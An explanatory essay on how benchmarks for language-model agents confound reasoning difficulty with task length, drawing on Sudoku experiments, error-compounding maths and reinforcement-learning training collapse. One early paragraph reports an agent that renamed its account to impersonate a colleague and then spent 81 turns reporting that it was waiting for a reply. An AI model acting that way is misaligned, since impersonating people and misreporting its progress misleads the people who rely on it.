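# Separating reasoning difficulty from interaction length in benchmarks for language-model agents

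## What are reasoning difficulty and interaction length, and why does one score mix them?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action in an environment, such as a website, a file system or a puzzle, and sees the result before choosing the next. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check for each, and usually report one score, the share of tasks the agent completed. This score tends to fall as tasks get longer. It can fall because a step needs reasoning that the model cannot do, or because a task has so many steps that the model gets one wrong even though each is easy.

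### Turns, actions and the distance to the goal

In a Sudoku, the player fills the empty cells of a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Suppose an agent has a grid with ten empty cells and an environment that accepts one cell per move. The agent reads the grid, names a cell and a digit, and receives the updated grid. A turn is one response by the model together with the environment's reply. An atomic action is the smallest move the environment accepts, here filling one cell. A trajectory is the full record of a run, with alternating observations and actions. In *Agentic ESOpt*, a paper on training agents, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) write it as τ = (o₁, a₁, …, o_H, a_H), where H is the number of turns before the run ends.

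The goal distance is the smallest number of atomic actions needed to reach the goal from the starting state. For this puzzle it is ten. Zheng and colleagues define the same quantity as the length of the shortest successful trajectory and set it to 5, 10 or 15 by blanking that many cells.

An agent may need more turns than that. Suppose it fills nine cells correctly, puts a wrong digit in the tenth, overwrites it, and loses one more turn to a badly formatted move that the environment rejects. Its effective horizon, the number of turns it actually takes to reach the goal, is twelve. If the environment let it fill several cells at once, the effective horizon could drop below ten while the goal distance stayed the same. The interaction budget is the maximum number of turns the environment allows, and the test's designer sets it. With a budget of ten, this agent would have failed a puzzle that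 it solved in twelve turns.

Reasoning difficulty is how hard it is to work out the right action or solution from the information available, regardless of how many actions the agent must take. Two Sudoku grids with fifty empty cells each have the same goal distance, but a beginner may fill in the first cell by cell, while the second requires long chains of elimination before any digit is certain. In ordinary puzzles, reasoning difficulty and goal distance tend to rise together because blanking more cells also removes clues.

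The length of a run is a poor guide to the length of the task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The task would seem long if measured in turns, but only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

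### Turns, tokens and memory

Turns are also easy to confuse with tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three properties that researchers often conflate. A long-horizon task requires many sequential decisions or actions. A long-context model can take many tokens into account at once. A whole system has long-term memory if information available at one step or session remains available later.

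Each can vary without the others. The Sudoku agent of Zheng and colleagues needs only the current grid to choose its next move, so a puzzle with many empty cells takes many turns but little context and no memory of earlier turns. But a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it places a single digit. A system that stores a user's preferences between short, unrelated conversations has long-term memory even if it never does a long task. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that Wang and colleagues cite, exceed 20 million tokens, but the individual decisions are simple.

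Chen and colleagues also distinguish the agent from its harness, the surrounding software that runs the loop, calls tools, stores notes and retries failed steps. They report a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. A failure on a long task may therefore come from the harness rather than from the model's reasoning or steadiness, for example because the harness's summary omitted a fact that the next step required.

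### How small errors compound

The simplest account of why length hurts is a product of probabilities. Call the probability of doing one unit of work correctly the step accuracy, p. If every step succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others, and the agent can never repair an error, then two steps in a row succeed with probability p × p and t steps with probability pᵗ. To find the length at which success falls to a chosen rate s, set pᵗ = s and take logarithms:

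t = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and uses it to relate single-step accuracy to the length of task a model can finish. The table gives some values.

| Step accuracy | Success on 10 steps | Success on 20 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 12% | about 7 steps | about 2 steps |
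| 0.95 | 60% | 36% | about 14 steps | about 4 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% | about 69 steps | about 22 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | about 693 steps | about 223 steps |

Raising a model's per-step success rate p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point on a single step, but the number of steps it can complete with 50% success grows tenfold. This is because ln(p) is almost exactly minus the error rate when p is close to 1, so the length at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. A short test would hardly distinguish a model at 0.99 from one at 0.999, because both would score near 100%.

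The formula makes two strong assumptions: step accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and the model does not correct itself. Sinha and colleagues state these assumptions, present the result as an illustration, and then show that real models violate both.

The Sudoku with ten empty cells shows how much the ban on recovery matters. An agent that chooses correctly on each turn with probability 0.9 solves 35% of puzzles if one wrong move ends the run. If the environment instead rejects wrong moves, so that each only uses up a turn, and the interaction budget is twelve, the agent solves 89%. The two spare turns more than double the score, although the agent's reasoning is no better.

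*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the independent-step model with 23,392 runs by ten language models. Average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. For most models, success fell more from short to medium tasks than pᵗ predicts. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, in which an agent makes a wrong tool call or forms a wrong hypothesis and then tends to persist in it.

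Correlation alone would have the opposite effect. If average step accuracy stays the same but errors cluster in a few runs, more runs are free of errors and the success rate is higher than pᵗ. A steeper fall needs another cause, such as errors becoming more likely as a task proceeds or longer tasks containing harder steps. The small rise at the end of the series points at least partly to differences in step difficulty, because success can't rise with length if step accuracy is fixed. The tasks in the four groups probably differ in more than length.

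### One success rate, several causes

An agent's final score on a task reflects only the product of its success probabilities at each step, so infinitely many combinations of step probabilities give the same score. For example, an agent with a 0.95 probability of success at each of twenty steps completes the task about 36% of the time. Its completion rate is the same if nineteen steps are certain to succeed and the other has a 0.36 probability of success.

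Recording where each run first goes wrong helps to tell these two tasks apart. The first errors are spread along the task with twenty equally risky steps, but they all fall in the same place in the task with one hard step. Changing the length also helps, since cutting the first task to ten steps raises its success rate to 60%, while removing ten of the certain steps from the second leaves it at 36%. Running each task again and counting successes does not help, because two independent runs both succeed about 13% of the time in either case.

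Some real tasks have one hard step, and a solver who misses that step gains nothing from being careful. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits the exponential model to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, using the time a human needs as the measure of length. It warns that these problems often reward a single correct mathematical reduction more than a long, error-free derivation.

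A curve of success against task length has a similar defect to a single score, because different lengths usually mean different tasks. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks have a step accuracy of 0.99 and the other half 0.8, with the same mixture at every length. Average success is 51% at ten steps and 30% at fifty. Someone who assumed that all the tasks were equally hard would infer a step accuracy of about 0.93 over the first ten steps and about 0.99 over the next forty, as if agents became more reliable during a task. Step accuracy actually stays constant within each kind of task, but by fifty steps the harder kind contributes almost no successes, so the easier kind determines the slope.

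METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plots agents' success rates against the time a human needs for each task. Some later analyses of such curves inferred that an agent's risk of failure declines as it works through a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves cannot support this inference. Whenever a standard form of the curve has a slope parameter below one, the same curve can result from a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks recover some of the missing information. If an agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, two runs both succeed as often as one does. If all tasks of a given length are equally risky, the probability that two runs both succeed is the square of the success rate for one run.

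Even then, comparing short tasks with long ones relies on the opening steps of a long task being as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this on chains of small calculations, where each value is the previous one multiplied by one listed number and added to another. The model, Qwen3-8B, worked through 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 values right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain stopped there, and in 573 of 800 when the same 24 steps began a chain of 48.

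A follow-up experiment found that most of the apparent penalty for more steps on Qwen3-8B came from longer input. The shorter task led by 9.5 percentage points this time. Doubling the lists of numbers in the prompt lowered the score by 11.5 points, and asking for 48 values instead of 24 lowered it by 1.3. An added instruction, needed for the comparison, offset about 3.3 points of that loss. On a second model, the longer lists explained about half of the effect. Each chain was given in one response, so extra turns did not contribute to these results.

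### Difficulty labels that count turns

Benchmark designers often need to sort tasks by difficulty, and the number of turns is a convenient measure. Park and Kwon (2026), in *Multi²*, used it for ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent carries out procedures such as boiling water or wiring a circuit. They ran their own agent on each task several times, averaged the number of steps per run, and divided the tasks into easy, medium and hard groups of similar size. The average included failed runs, so a task with a short solution can land in the hard group if the agent wandered until the run was stopped.

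That makes the label partly circular, because failure lengthens runs, long runs are labeled "hard", and agents then score lower on the hard group. This probably doesn't make Park and Kwon's system look better than it is, since the tasks they called hard are the ones on which that system wandered, and they still report that it holds up best there. But they interpret performance on hard tasks as a measure of how well an agent keeps track of its goal over a long interaction. The grouping can't support that interpretation, because some of those tasks may have been short ones with a step that the agent couldn't work out.

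*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has 108 tasks in 32 software applications, including email, spreadsheets and online shops, with a budget of 100 turns per task. The study averaged the turns for each task across all the models tested, then used those averages to split the tasks into three equal groups, from easy to hard. Groups with more turns generally had lower success rates. But the medium and hard groups did not differ significantly, and two leading models of 2025, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5, scored higher on the hard group than on the medium one. With 36 tasks in a group, a modest gap could easily go undetected, and the reversal may be noise. Still, if the labels reflected difficulty accurately, success rates should have fallen more clearly from each group to the next.

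Li and colleagues suggest that models may have ended tasks too early, before exploring what was available. An early exit shortens the average and moves a difficult task towards the easy end. Their overall results show how loosely turns track anything:

| Model | Average turns per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.3 | 3.7% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 20.2 | 38.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 26.5 | 10.5% |

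The models that took the fewest and the most turns both did badly, presumably for different reasons. Goal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to complete a task, would be a better basis for sorting because it does not depend on which model attempts the task. It is easy to state for a Sudoku, but for a request to update a company's hiring records from a folder of CVs, someone would first have to find the shortest route through the software. Even then, reasoning difficulty would remain unmeasured. A few benchmarks avoid the problem by setting length and difficulty separately.

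### Different remedies, different forecasts

If an agent fails because one step is beyond it, it needs a stronger model, more time to think, or a missing piece of knowledge. If it fails because many easy steps each carry a small risk, the designer can instead check each action, make errors reversible, or reduce the number of turns. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) lengthened the sequence of actions while keeping the decision rules and the structure of the reasoning the same, and found that length alone could make training unstable. Bundling several steps into one higher-level action and dividing the goal into subgoals both helped, though neither would teach a model to make a deduction that is beyond it.

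Developers who misdiagnose why an agent fails waste effort on the wrong fix. In *The Tool Decathlon*, GPT-5 completed 30.6% of tasks at its ordinary setting and 29.0% with more reasoning effort, a difference within the variation between runs. The failures were evidently not due to too little thinking, although some may have involved steps that no amount of thinking would have solved.

The opposite mistake is to blame a failed run's length for the failure. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, tracing each failure back to its earliest fault. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. These annotations are a model's judgement, and in 37 of the 88 runs that also had a human label, the model placed the origin earlier than the step the human had marked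 as decisive. Even so, much of the length in such runs looks like the result of an error.

Short benchmarks and long tasks can also lead to different forecasts. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses the compounding model to explain why the length of task that AI systems can complete has grown exponentially. That length is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate per step. If the error rate falls as a power of computing power, and computing power grows exponentially, the length grows exponentially too. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that ever smaller gains in step accuracy are enough to sustain the trend. At a 50% success rate, going from 64 steps to 128 requires step accuracy to improve by about half a percentage point, and going from 128 to 256 requires about half that gain. On this view, scores on short benchmarks can stay flat while AI systems improve rapidly on long tasks.

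The extrapolation holds only where small, repeated errors are the obstacle. Consider the two tasks that an agent completes 36% of the time. Halving the error rate on routine steps raises the success rate to 60% on the task with twenty equally risky steps. The success rate on the task with one hard step stays at 36%, because the agent already completed its routine steps without error. If the model instead stays the same and each task doubles in length, with twenty more routine steps of the kind it already has, the success rate falls to 13% on the first task and remains 36% on the second.

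## How can Sudoku be made longer without being made harder?

Kim and colleagues wanted tasks that need more moves but no new kind of reasoning. They took Sudoku puzzles that can be solved with basic techniques, set the length by the number of empty cells, and kept only those that their starting model could solve in a single response. They then trained models to play these puzzles over many turns.

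### Building the puzzles

In an easy Sudoku, a player can usually find a cell whose row, column and box already contain eight different digits, so only the ninth fits. Another basic technique is to look for a digit that has only one possible place left in a row, column or box. Harder puzzles require the player to compare several undecided cells at once, or to guess a digit and follow its consequences to a contradiction. If every puzzle can be solved with basic techniques alone, the model can't fail a long puzzle for lack of an advanced deduction that the short puzzles don't require.

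The researchers grouped the puzzles into levels by goal distance, which here equals the number of empty cells.

They then turned each puzzle into a single-turn proxy, in which the model receives the whole grid and must return the complete solution in one response. A success filter removes the puzzles that the starting model fails in this form. If the model later fails one of the remaining puzzles turn by turn, an inability to work out the digits is an unlikely cause, because the model has already produced all of them. This argument is not conclusive, since the same puzzle may be a different problem when played move by move, and a single success may be luck.

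Each surviving puzzle becomes a multi-turn task in two versions. In one, the model fills one cell per turn. In the other, it can use macro actions to fill several cells at once, so a grid with thirty empty cells takes six turns at five cells each. Both versions have the same clues, solution and goal distance. Comparing them therefore rules out the explanation that the longer tasks were harder puzzles, which comparing short puzzles with long ones cannot do.

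The study has a parallel set of tasks in Rush Hour, a sliding puzzle in which cars and trucks block one another on a small grid and the player must free a path for one car. Each vehicle moves only forwards or backwards, and the goal distance is the fewest moves that get the car out. It is a useful second case because the order of moves matters much more than in Sudoku, where a player can place any digit that is already certain. But it is harder to defend the claim that longer Rush Hour puzzles add steps without changing the reasoning. The rules stay the same, but finding a twenty-move route usually means searching through many more positions than finding a five-move one. The argument therefore depends more on the single-turn test, which checks whether the model can find the route at all.

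### Do fewer clues make each move harder?

Blanking more cells makes a Sudoku longer, but it also removes clues. In *From Zero to Sudoku Hero*, an account of its work on the game, the chip company Cerebras observes that more empty cells usually mean more options, and so more guesses for a program that solves by trial and error. People instead use about eight to ten rules that can be ranked by difficulty, and a puzzle can be rated by the hardest rule it requires.

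Restricting a puzzle to basic techniques caps that rating by limiting the difficulty of the hardest step, but the average step can still vary in difficulty. A player can fill the only empty cell in a row at a glance, but if the row has four empty cells, the player may have to check the column and box of each before settling one. Both deductions are basic, but the second takes more work and offers more chances to misread the grid. A nearly full grid also has an easy move almost anywhere, while a sparse one may have only a few cells that basic techniques can settle at that point, and the player must find them.

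So "basic techniques only" probably does not keep reasoning equal across levels. The follow-up by Zheng and colleagues, with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells, gives some idea of how much this could matter. Before any training, Qwen3.5-4B solved 63.5% of the shortest puzzles. With constant step accuracy, it would have solved about 40% of the ten-cell puzzles and 26% of the fifteen-cell ones, but it solved 31% and 10%. The larger Qwen3.5-27B solved 86% of the shortest puzzles. Constant step accuracy would have given 75% and 65% on the longer ones, but it solved 50% and 28%. There were only 32 test puzzles at each length, but the larger model's shortfall at fifteen cells is too large to attribute to chance. Either each move was harder on the sparser grids, or the model became less accurate over longer games. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that extra blanks change the amount of missing information as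 well as the number of moves, and they do not present their puzzles as a pure test of length.

One remedy is to measure how much deduction each puzzle requires. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), which tests models on Sudoku grids shown as images, calculates this with a solving program and grades its puzzles accordingly. A designer could use such a measure to match short and long puzzles on the average deduction per move as well as on the hardest technique.

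A Sudoku gets easier as it fills up, so another remedy is to compare a model's accuracy on equally full grids, early in a short run and late in a long one. After thirty correct moves, a puzzle that began with forty empty cells poses much the same problem as one that began with ten. The comparison could use the step accuracy of Kim and colleagues, who count a move as correct if it fills an empty cell with its one right digit. It would show whether the length of the run itself lowers accuracy, but it would need care, because runs that reach the last ten cells without an error are more likely to come from easy puzzles.

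Removing clues weakens comparisons between levels, but it does not affect the comparison between filling one cell per turn and filling several, because both use the same grids. The evidence about length should therefore come mainly from the second comparison.

### Why long runs are hard to learn from

Kim and colleagues first used supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce correct examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the task itself and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. They trace the trouble with long puzzles to two familiar problems in reinforcement learning. Exploration is the problem of finding a successful sequence of actions, and credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a run led to its success or failure.

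A calculation shows how quickly exploration becomes difficult. Suppose a model attempts each puzzle eight times, chooses the right digit 80% of the time, can't correct mistakes, and earns a reward only for a completed grid.

| Empty cells | Chance that one run succeeds | Chance that at least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 96% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 25% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 1% |

The last column matters because of how a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), learns. It runs the model several times on the same puzzle and compares the rewards. Run i receives the score

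Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε),

where Rᵢ is its reward and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm makes the actions in runs with positive scores more likely and those in runs with negative scores less likely. If all eight runs fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. At thirty empty cells that would happen 99% of the time.

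Now suppose one of the eight runs succeeds, with a reward of 1, and the other seven fail, with a reward of 0. The successful run scores about 2.65 and each failed run about −0.38, and the algorithm applies each score to every action in that run. At this level of accuracy, a failed run of fifteen moves contains about three wrong digits, so the algorithm discourages about twelve correct moves as strongly as the three mistakes. Over many runs the mistakes should still stand out, because correct moves appear more often in successful runs, but the number of runs needed grows with length. Zheng and colleagues derive that the variance of the learning signal grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns, assuming that individual actions are only weakly related to the final reward and to one another.

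*h1* (2025) shows that, in a simplified model of multi-step reasoning, training directly on full-length tasks with a reward only for the final answer requires a number of samples per update that grows exponentially with task length. Training on short tasks first and gradually lengthening them avoids this exponential growth, as does rewarding every correct step.

Neither problem depends on how hard the deductions are. A model that copied digits from an answer sheet with the same 80% accuracy would face the same odds in the table. So length could plausibly disrupt training even if the researchers had held reasoning difficulty perfectly constant.

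### Collapse and recovery

Reinforcement learning steadily improved the models on short levels. On long ones, training became severely unstable and performance collapsed. According to the research index labindex, the main subject was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with further checks on a model of about 4 billion parameters and on two commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

When the researchers let the model fill several cells per turn, training on long puzzles became stable again and success rates rose. They then took a model trained with these macro actions and continued training it with one cell per turn. According to labindex, it eventually collapsed. This is stronger evidence about the effect of length than the first collapse, because the model had already learned to solve the puzzles and didn't have to find its first successes by chance. However, the switch also changed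 the answer format the model had practised, which may have caused some of the damage.

Macro actions can have a fixed size or let the model choose how many cells to fill. If the size is fixed at four, a model that is certain of only two cells has to guess the others or work out a longer chain of deductions before it acts. Thirty cells also don't divide evenly into groups of four. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that flexible macro actions did better than fixed ones. However, the number of turns in a flexible version partly reflects the model's skill, since a confident model can fill more cells at a time.

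Zheng and colleagues show how much a collapse can depend on the training method. They trained Qwen3.5-4B separately at each length, on 32 puzzles, and rewarded it only for a finished grid.

| Training method | 5 empty cells | 10 empty cells | 15 empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| PPO | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0% |
| GRPO (better of two settings) | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| Evolution strategies | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |

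PPO, or proximal policy optimization, uses a second model to estimate how promising each position is. It gave the best result at five cells but destroyed the model's ability to solve the puzzles at fifteen. Zheng and colleagues attribute the loss to the second model, which could not learn reliable estimates when the only reward came at the end. Evolution strategies instead make slightly altered copies of the model, here 32 of them, let each attempt the puzzles, and move the parameters towards the copies that scored best. Because they compare whole copies, they do not have to work out how much each move contributed to the result.

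At fifteen cells, evolution strategies solved four more of the 32 puzzles than GRPO, which is weak evidence that it is the better method. The difference from PPO is much larger, with the same model ending at 0% or 53% on puzzles of the same length, depending on the training method. Length alone therefore does not explain the collapse.

The turn records also show that a weak agent makes its own task longer. The environment allowed 45 turns for the fifteen-cell puzzles, and agents trained by ordinary reinforcement-learning methods often used them all. The agent trained with evolution strategies finished in an average of 15.4 turns. For much of training, then, some models were learning from runs up to three times as long as the goal distance, and many of the extra turns were unproductive moves.

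Long runs also cause problems outside puzzles. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains agents that answer research questions by searching for text and images. An agent trained with a fixed limit of 75 turns at first scored close to one limited to 25 turns on validation questions, but its score declined with further training. The agent did not depend on a rare reward at the end of a run, because it was learning to match a stronger model's word-by-word choices. The paper instead points to long stretches of poor actions after an agent has lost the right line of research. It therefore starts training with a low limit and raises it in stages. Long runs can evidently spoil training in more ways than the two that Kim and colleagues describe.

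Kim and colleagues also tested WebShop, a simulated online store in which an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. Reducing the number of effective steps helped there too, which suggests that the remedy is not limited to logic puzzles. The result is weaker evidence about the cause, because a longer shopping task may also involve a vaguer description or more similar products, and designers cannot adjust its length as cleanly as they can adjust a Sudoku's by blanking cells.

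### Dividing the puzzle into subgoals

The researchers' other remedy was subgoal decomposition, which divides a task into smaller goals and rewards the agent for reaching each one. In Sudoku, completing one of the nine boxes is a natural subgoal. The agent may still fill one cell per turn, so the puzzle takes as many turns as before, but there are fewer turns before the next reward.

If the model that fills each cell correctly 80% of the time must complete all fifteen empty cells to earn a reward, it earns one in 3.5% of runs. If the designer instead divides the cells into three groups of five and rewards each group separately, the model completes any given group in 33% of runs. Eight runs then almost always include at least one success and one failure on a given group, so the algorithm can compare them. A mistake in the third group also no longer counts against correct moves in the first.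 *h1* derives the same benefit for rewards at every step, which are a finer-grained version of this scheme.

Using subgoals requires knowing what counts as partial progress. This is easy in Sudoku, where each empty cell has one correct digit and a program can check a box as soon as it is full. It is harder in Rush Hour, because a good move may first take a vehicle away from where it needs to end up. A reward for partial progress could teach the agent to avoid such moves.

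The timing of this feedback also matters for a benchmark. The final test can remain the original puzzle if subgoal rewards are used only in training. But if the agent also learns during the test that a box is wrong, it can repair the box, which makes the task easier. A higher score would then reflect both better training and the extra information.

Macro actions and subgoals both helped, which supports the idea that the distance between an action and its reward contributes to the instability, but they work somewhat differently. A model that fills five cells in one turn still has to get the same five digits right. If its error rate per digit stays the same, it is no more likely to finish the grid correctly. The gain from macro actions must then come from another source, such as fewer badly formatted responses, less rereading of the grid, or a learning signal spread over fewer decisions.

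### An unstable training run is not a low test score

Kim and colleagues draw a conclusion about training, whereas benchmarks usually test a model whose parameters no longer change. That model could fail on long tasks because small errors accumulate, even if its training went smoothly. Conversely, a training method that avoids the collapse could produce a model that handles long tasks well.

The model solved 10% of the fifteen-cell puzzles before training, none after training with PPO, and 53% after training with evolution strategies. The zero therefore mainly reflects a failure of the training method, but someone who tested only the PPO-trained model might conclude that the puzzles were too long for it.

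To measure how length affects a trained model, a researcher would keep its weights fixed, give it the same puzzles in both conditions, and compare its success when it fills one cell per turn and when it fills several. The checks on GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash presumably come closer to this than the training curves do, since outside researchers can't freely retrain commercial models. The checks therefore deserve more weight in any argument about benchmark scores.

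Even that comparison would not separate the effect of more turns from the effect of a longer input, because a model that takes more turns often receives a longer record of its earlier moves. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, argue that this growing history limits models in reinforcement learning. In their experiments, models that received the current board did better on Sudoku than models that received the accumulating list of actions. Macro actions reduce both the number of turns and the length of this list, so some of their benefit may come from the shorter input.

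The growing record of past turns is unlikely to fully explain why longer games cause failures. In Zheng and colleagues' Sudoku environment, the current grid is enough for choosing a move, yet PPO still collapsed. A direct test would fix the number of turns and show some models the full history and others only the current grid.

### Transfer to longer puzzles

Agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without further training. Kim and colleagues call this horizon generalization and found more of it in models trained with fewer effective steps.

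Some transfer from shorter to longer puzzles is expected even if the model learns nothing new. If its step accuracy is constant at 0.99, a model solves 82% of puzzles with twenty empty cells and 67% of those with forty. Experiments need to test whether step accuracy stays the same on longer tasks.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on correct examples of four-step workflows until it completed all of them. The model then completed 25% of eight-step workflows and none with sixteen steps. When it was given the correct earlier actions and asked only for the next one, it was right on 68.8% of the steps after the fourth in eight-step workflows and 50.4% in sixteen-step ones. At 68.8% per step, it would get four steps in a row right about 22% of the time, close to the 25% it achieved.

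Most of this failure came from the unfamiliar later steps, since the model had mastered the first four. Longer workflows also give the agent more and larger intermediate results to handle, and the study does not separate this effect from that of the number of steps. Models could learn the longer workflows if trained on them directly. Supervised examples supply the right action at every step, so this training avoids the exploration problem. This fits the view that the collapse in Sudoku is specific to reinforcement learning.

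The term "horizon generalization" predates the work on language models. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) used it for agents that learn to reach nearby goals and then succeed at distant ones. The paper's strict formal definition requires that an agent that acts optimally for all goals closer than some distance c also act optimally for every goal farther away.

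They link this to planning invariance, which means that an agent chooses the same action when aiming for a distant goal as when aiming for a suitable waypoint on the route. Such an agent gains nothing from being given waypoints. They prove that an agent can generalize in this way if it acts on a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a waypoint is never shorter than the direct distance. The proof repeatedly doubles the distance to the goal. If the agent acts optimally for all goals within distance c, it can treat a goal at distance 2c as two trips of length c, then a goal at 4c as two trips of 2c, and so on.

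Real agents lose some reliability each time the distance doubles, so Myers and colleagues define η as the fraction of the success rate that remains after a doubling. They trained simulated robots to reach goals up to ten metres away and tested them on longer journeys. In a winding maze, a method built around the triangle inequality kept 93% of its success rate when the distance doubled from 15 to 30 metres, while a standard method kept 10%. From 25 to 50 metres, the first method kept 25% and the standard method kept none. The advantage was smaller with a simulated humanoid, where the first method kept 69% against 60% in the shorter comparison and 24% against 16% in the longer one.

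If η stayed constant, success would fall slowly with distance. When errors can't be repaired, each doubling of the number of steps keeps a smaller share of the success rate. With a step accuracy of 0.99, going from 10 steps to 20 keeps 90% of it, from 20 to 40 keeps 82%, and from 40 to 80 keeps 67%. A robot that drifts off course can steer back, but a Sudoku agent may base further deductions on a wrong digit it has entered.

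The theorem also requires the agent to have mastered short trips from every starting point, which ordinary training on short Sudokus does not achieve. A model trained on puzzles with ten empty cells learns to finish nearly full grids. On a puzzle with forty empty cells, it has practised something like the last ten moves, but the first thirty take place on sparser grids than any in its training. To meet the condition, a designer would have to add short exercises on sparse grids, such as filling five cells correctly when forty are empty. Rewards for subgoals can provide that practice within a long puzzle.

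## Is a puzzle answered in one turn the same problem as one played move by move?

Kim and colleagues took a model's success at solving a Sudoku in a single response as evidence that it could also work out the digits turn by turn. That inference is most plausible when the player can see everything it needs from the start, because an agent that must first search for information has an extra problem to solve. But even when everything is visible, dividing a puzzle into turns changes more about the task than its length.

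### What else changes with the number of turns

An agent that plays move by move normally sees the new position after each move, whereas a model that answers in one response has to keep track of the position on its own. Some environments also signal whether a move was correct, which reveals part of the solution.

The two formats also differ in how freely a model can revise. In a single response, it can try a digit in its reasoning, find a contradiction and start again, because only the final answer counts. A model playing move by move has to commit to a move every turn, and can take it back only if the rules allow.

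A single response also keeps the puzzle and all the reasoning about it in one place. Over many turns, the harness determines what carries forward. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which ranks models on interactive games, includes results from two kinds of harness. One passes on notes the model chose to keep, and the other preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long conversations. Whether a model keeps its plan between moves could therefore depend on the harness.

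If a token limit applies to each response, an agent with more turns can reason for longer. A limit of 10,000 tokens per response allows 300,000 over thirty turns, though the agent may use many of them working out the same things again. The scoring rule also matters, because a wrong move might end the game, use up a turn, or do no harm if the agent corrects it later.

Some of these differences help an agent that plays move by move, and others hurt it. Splitting a puzzle into turns can therefore raise or lower the agent's score, and the change in score alone does not identify the cause.

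### Sudoku-Bench in both forms

*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models on 100 puzzles: 15 on four-by-four grids, 15 on six-by-six grids and 70 on nine-by-nine grids. Twenty of the puzzles are standard Sudokus. The rest add rules, such as a line along which the digits must increase. Many of these start with few digits or none, so the solver needs a "break-in", an insight into how the rules interact that makes the first digits certain.

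In single-shot mode, the model returns the whole solution in one response. In multi-step mode, it places at least one digit per response and then sees the updated board. It can't take a digit back, and the run ends at the first wrong digit. The model's context always includes the original instructions, but only its five latest responses.

In multi-step mode, each new turn confirms that all the digits so far are right, since a wrong one would have ended the run. The model may also place any number of digits per response, so it could submit the entire grid on the first turn. A model that used both the feedback and this option well should do no worse than in single-shot mode.

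On the four-by-four grids, nine of the thirteen models scored differently in the two modes:

| Model | Multi-step | Single-shot | Gap in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | +3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 60.0% | +2 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 53.3% | 40.0% | +2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 40.0% | 33.3% | +1 |
| o3-mini-high | 60.0% | 73.3% | −2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 40.0% | 53.3% | −2 |
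| Qwen QwQ 32B | 26.7% | 40.0% | −2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.7% | 40.0% | −2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.7% | 46.7% | −6 |

With 15 puzzles and one run each, each puzzle is worth 6.7 percentage points, so most of these gaps mean little. If only two puzzles came out differently for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each was equally likely to favour either mode, both would favour the same mode half the time. A gap of three puzzles, like DeepSeek R1's, would arise by chance at least a quarter of the time.

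Only Qwen3-30B-A3B's gap of six puzzles stands out. If the two modes were equally hard for it, a gap that large would arise by chance between 3% and 7% of the time, depending on how much the two sets of solved puzzles overlap. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the gap is the largest of thirteen comparisons. Together, the models solved 60 of 195 four-by-four puzzles in multi-step mode and 66 in single-shot mode, although Seely and colleagues write that feedback slightly improved results on the smaller puzzles.

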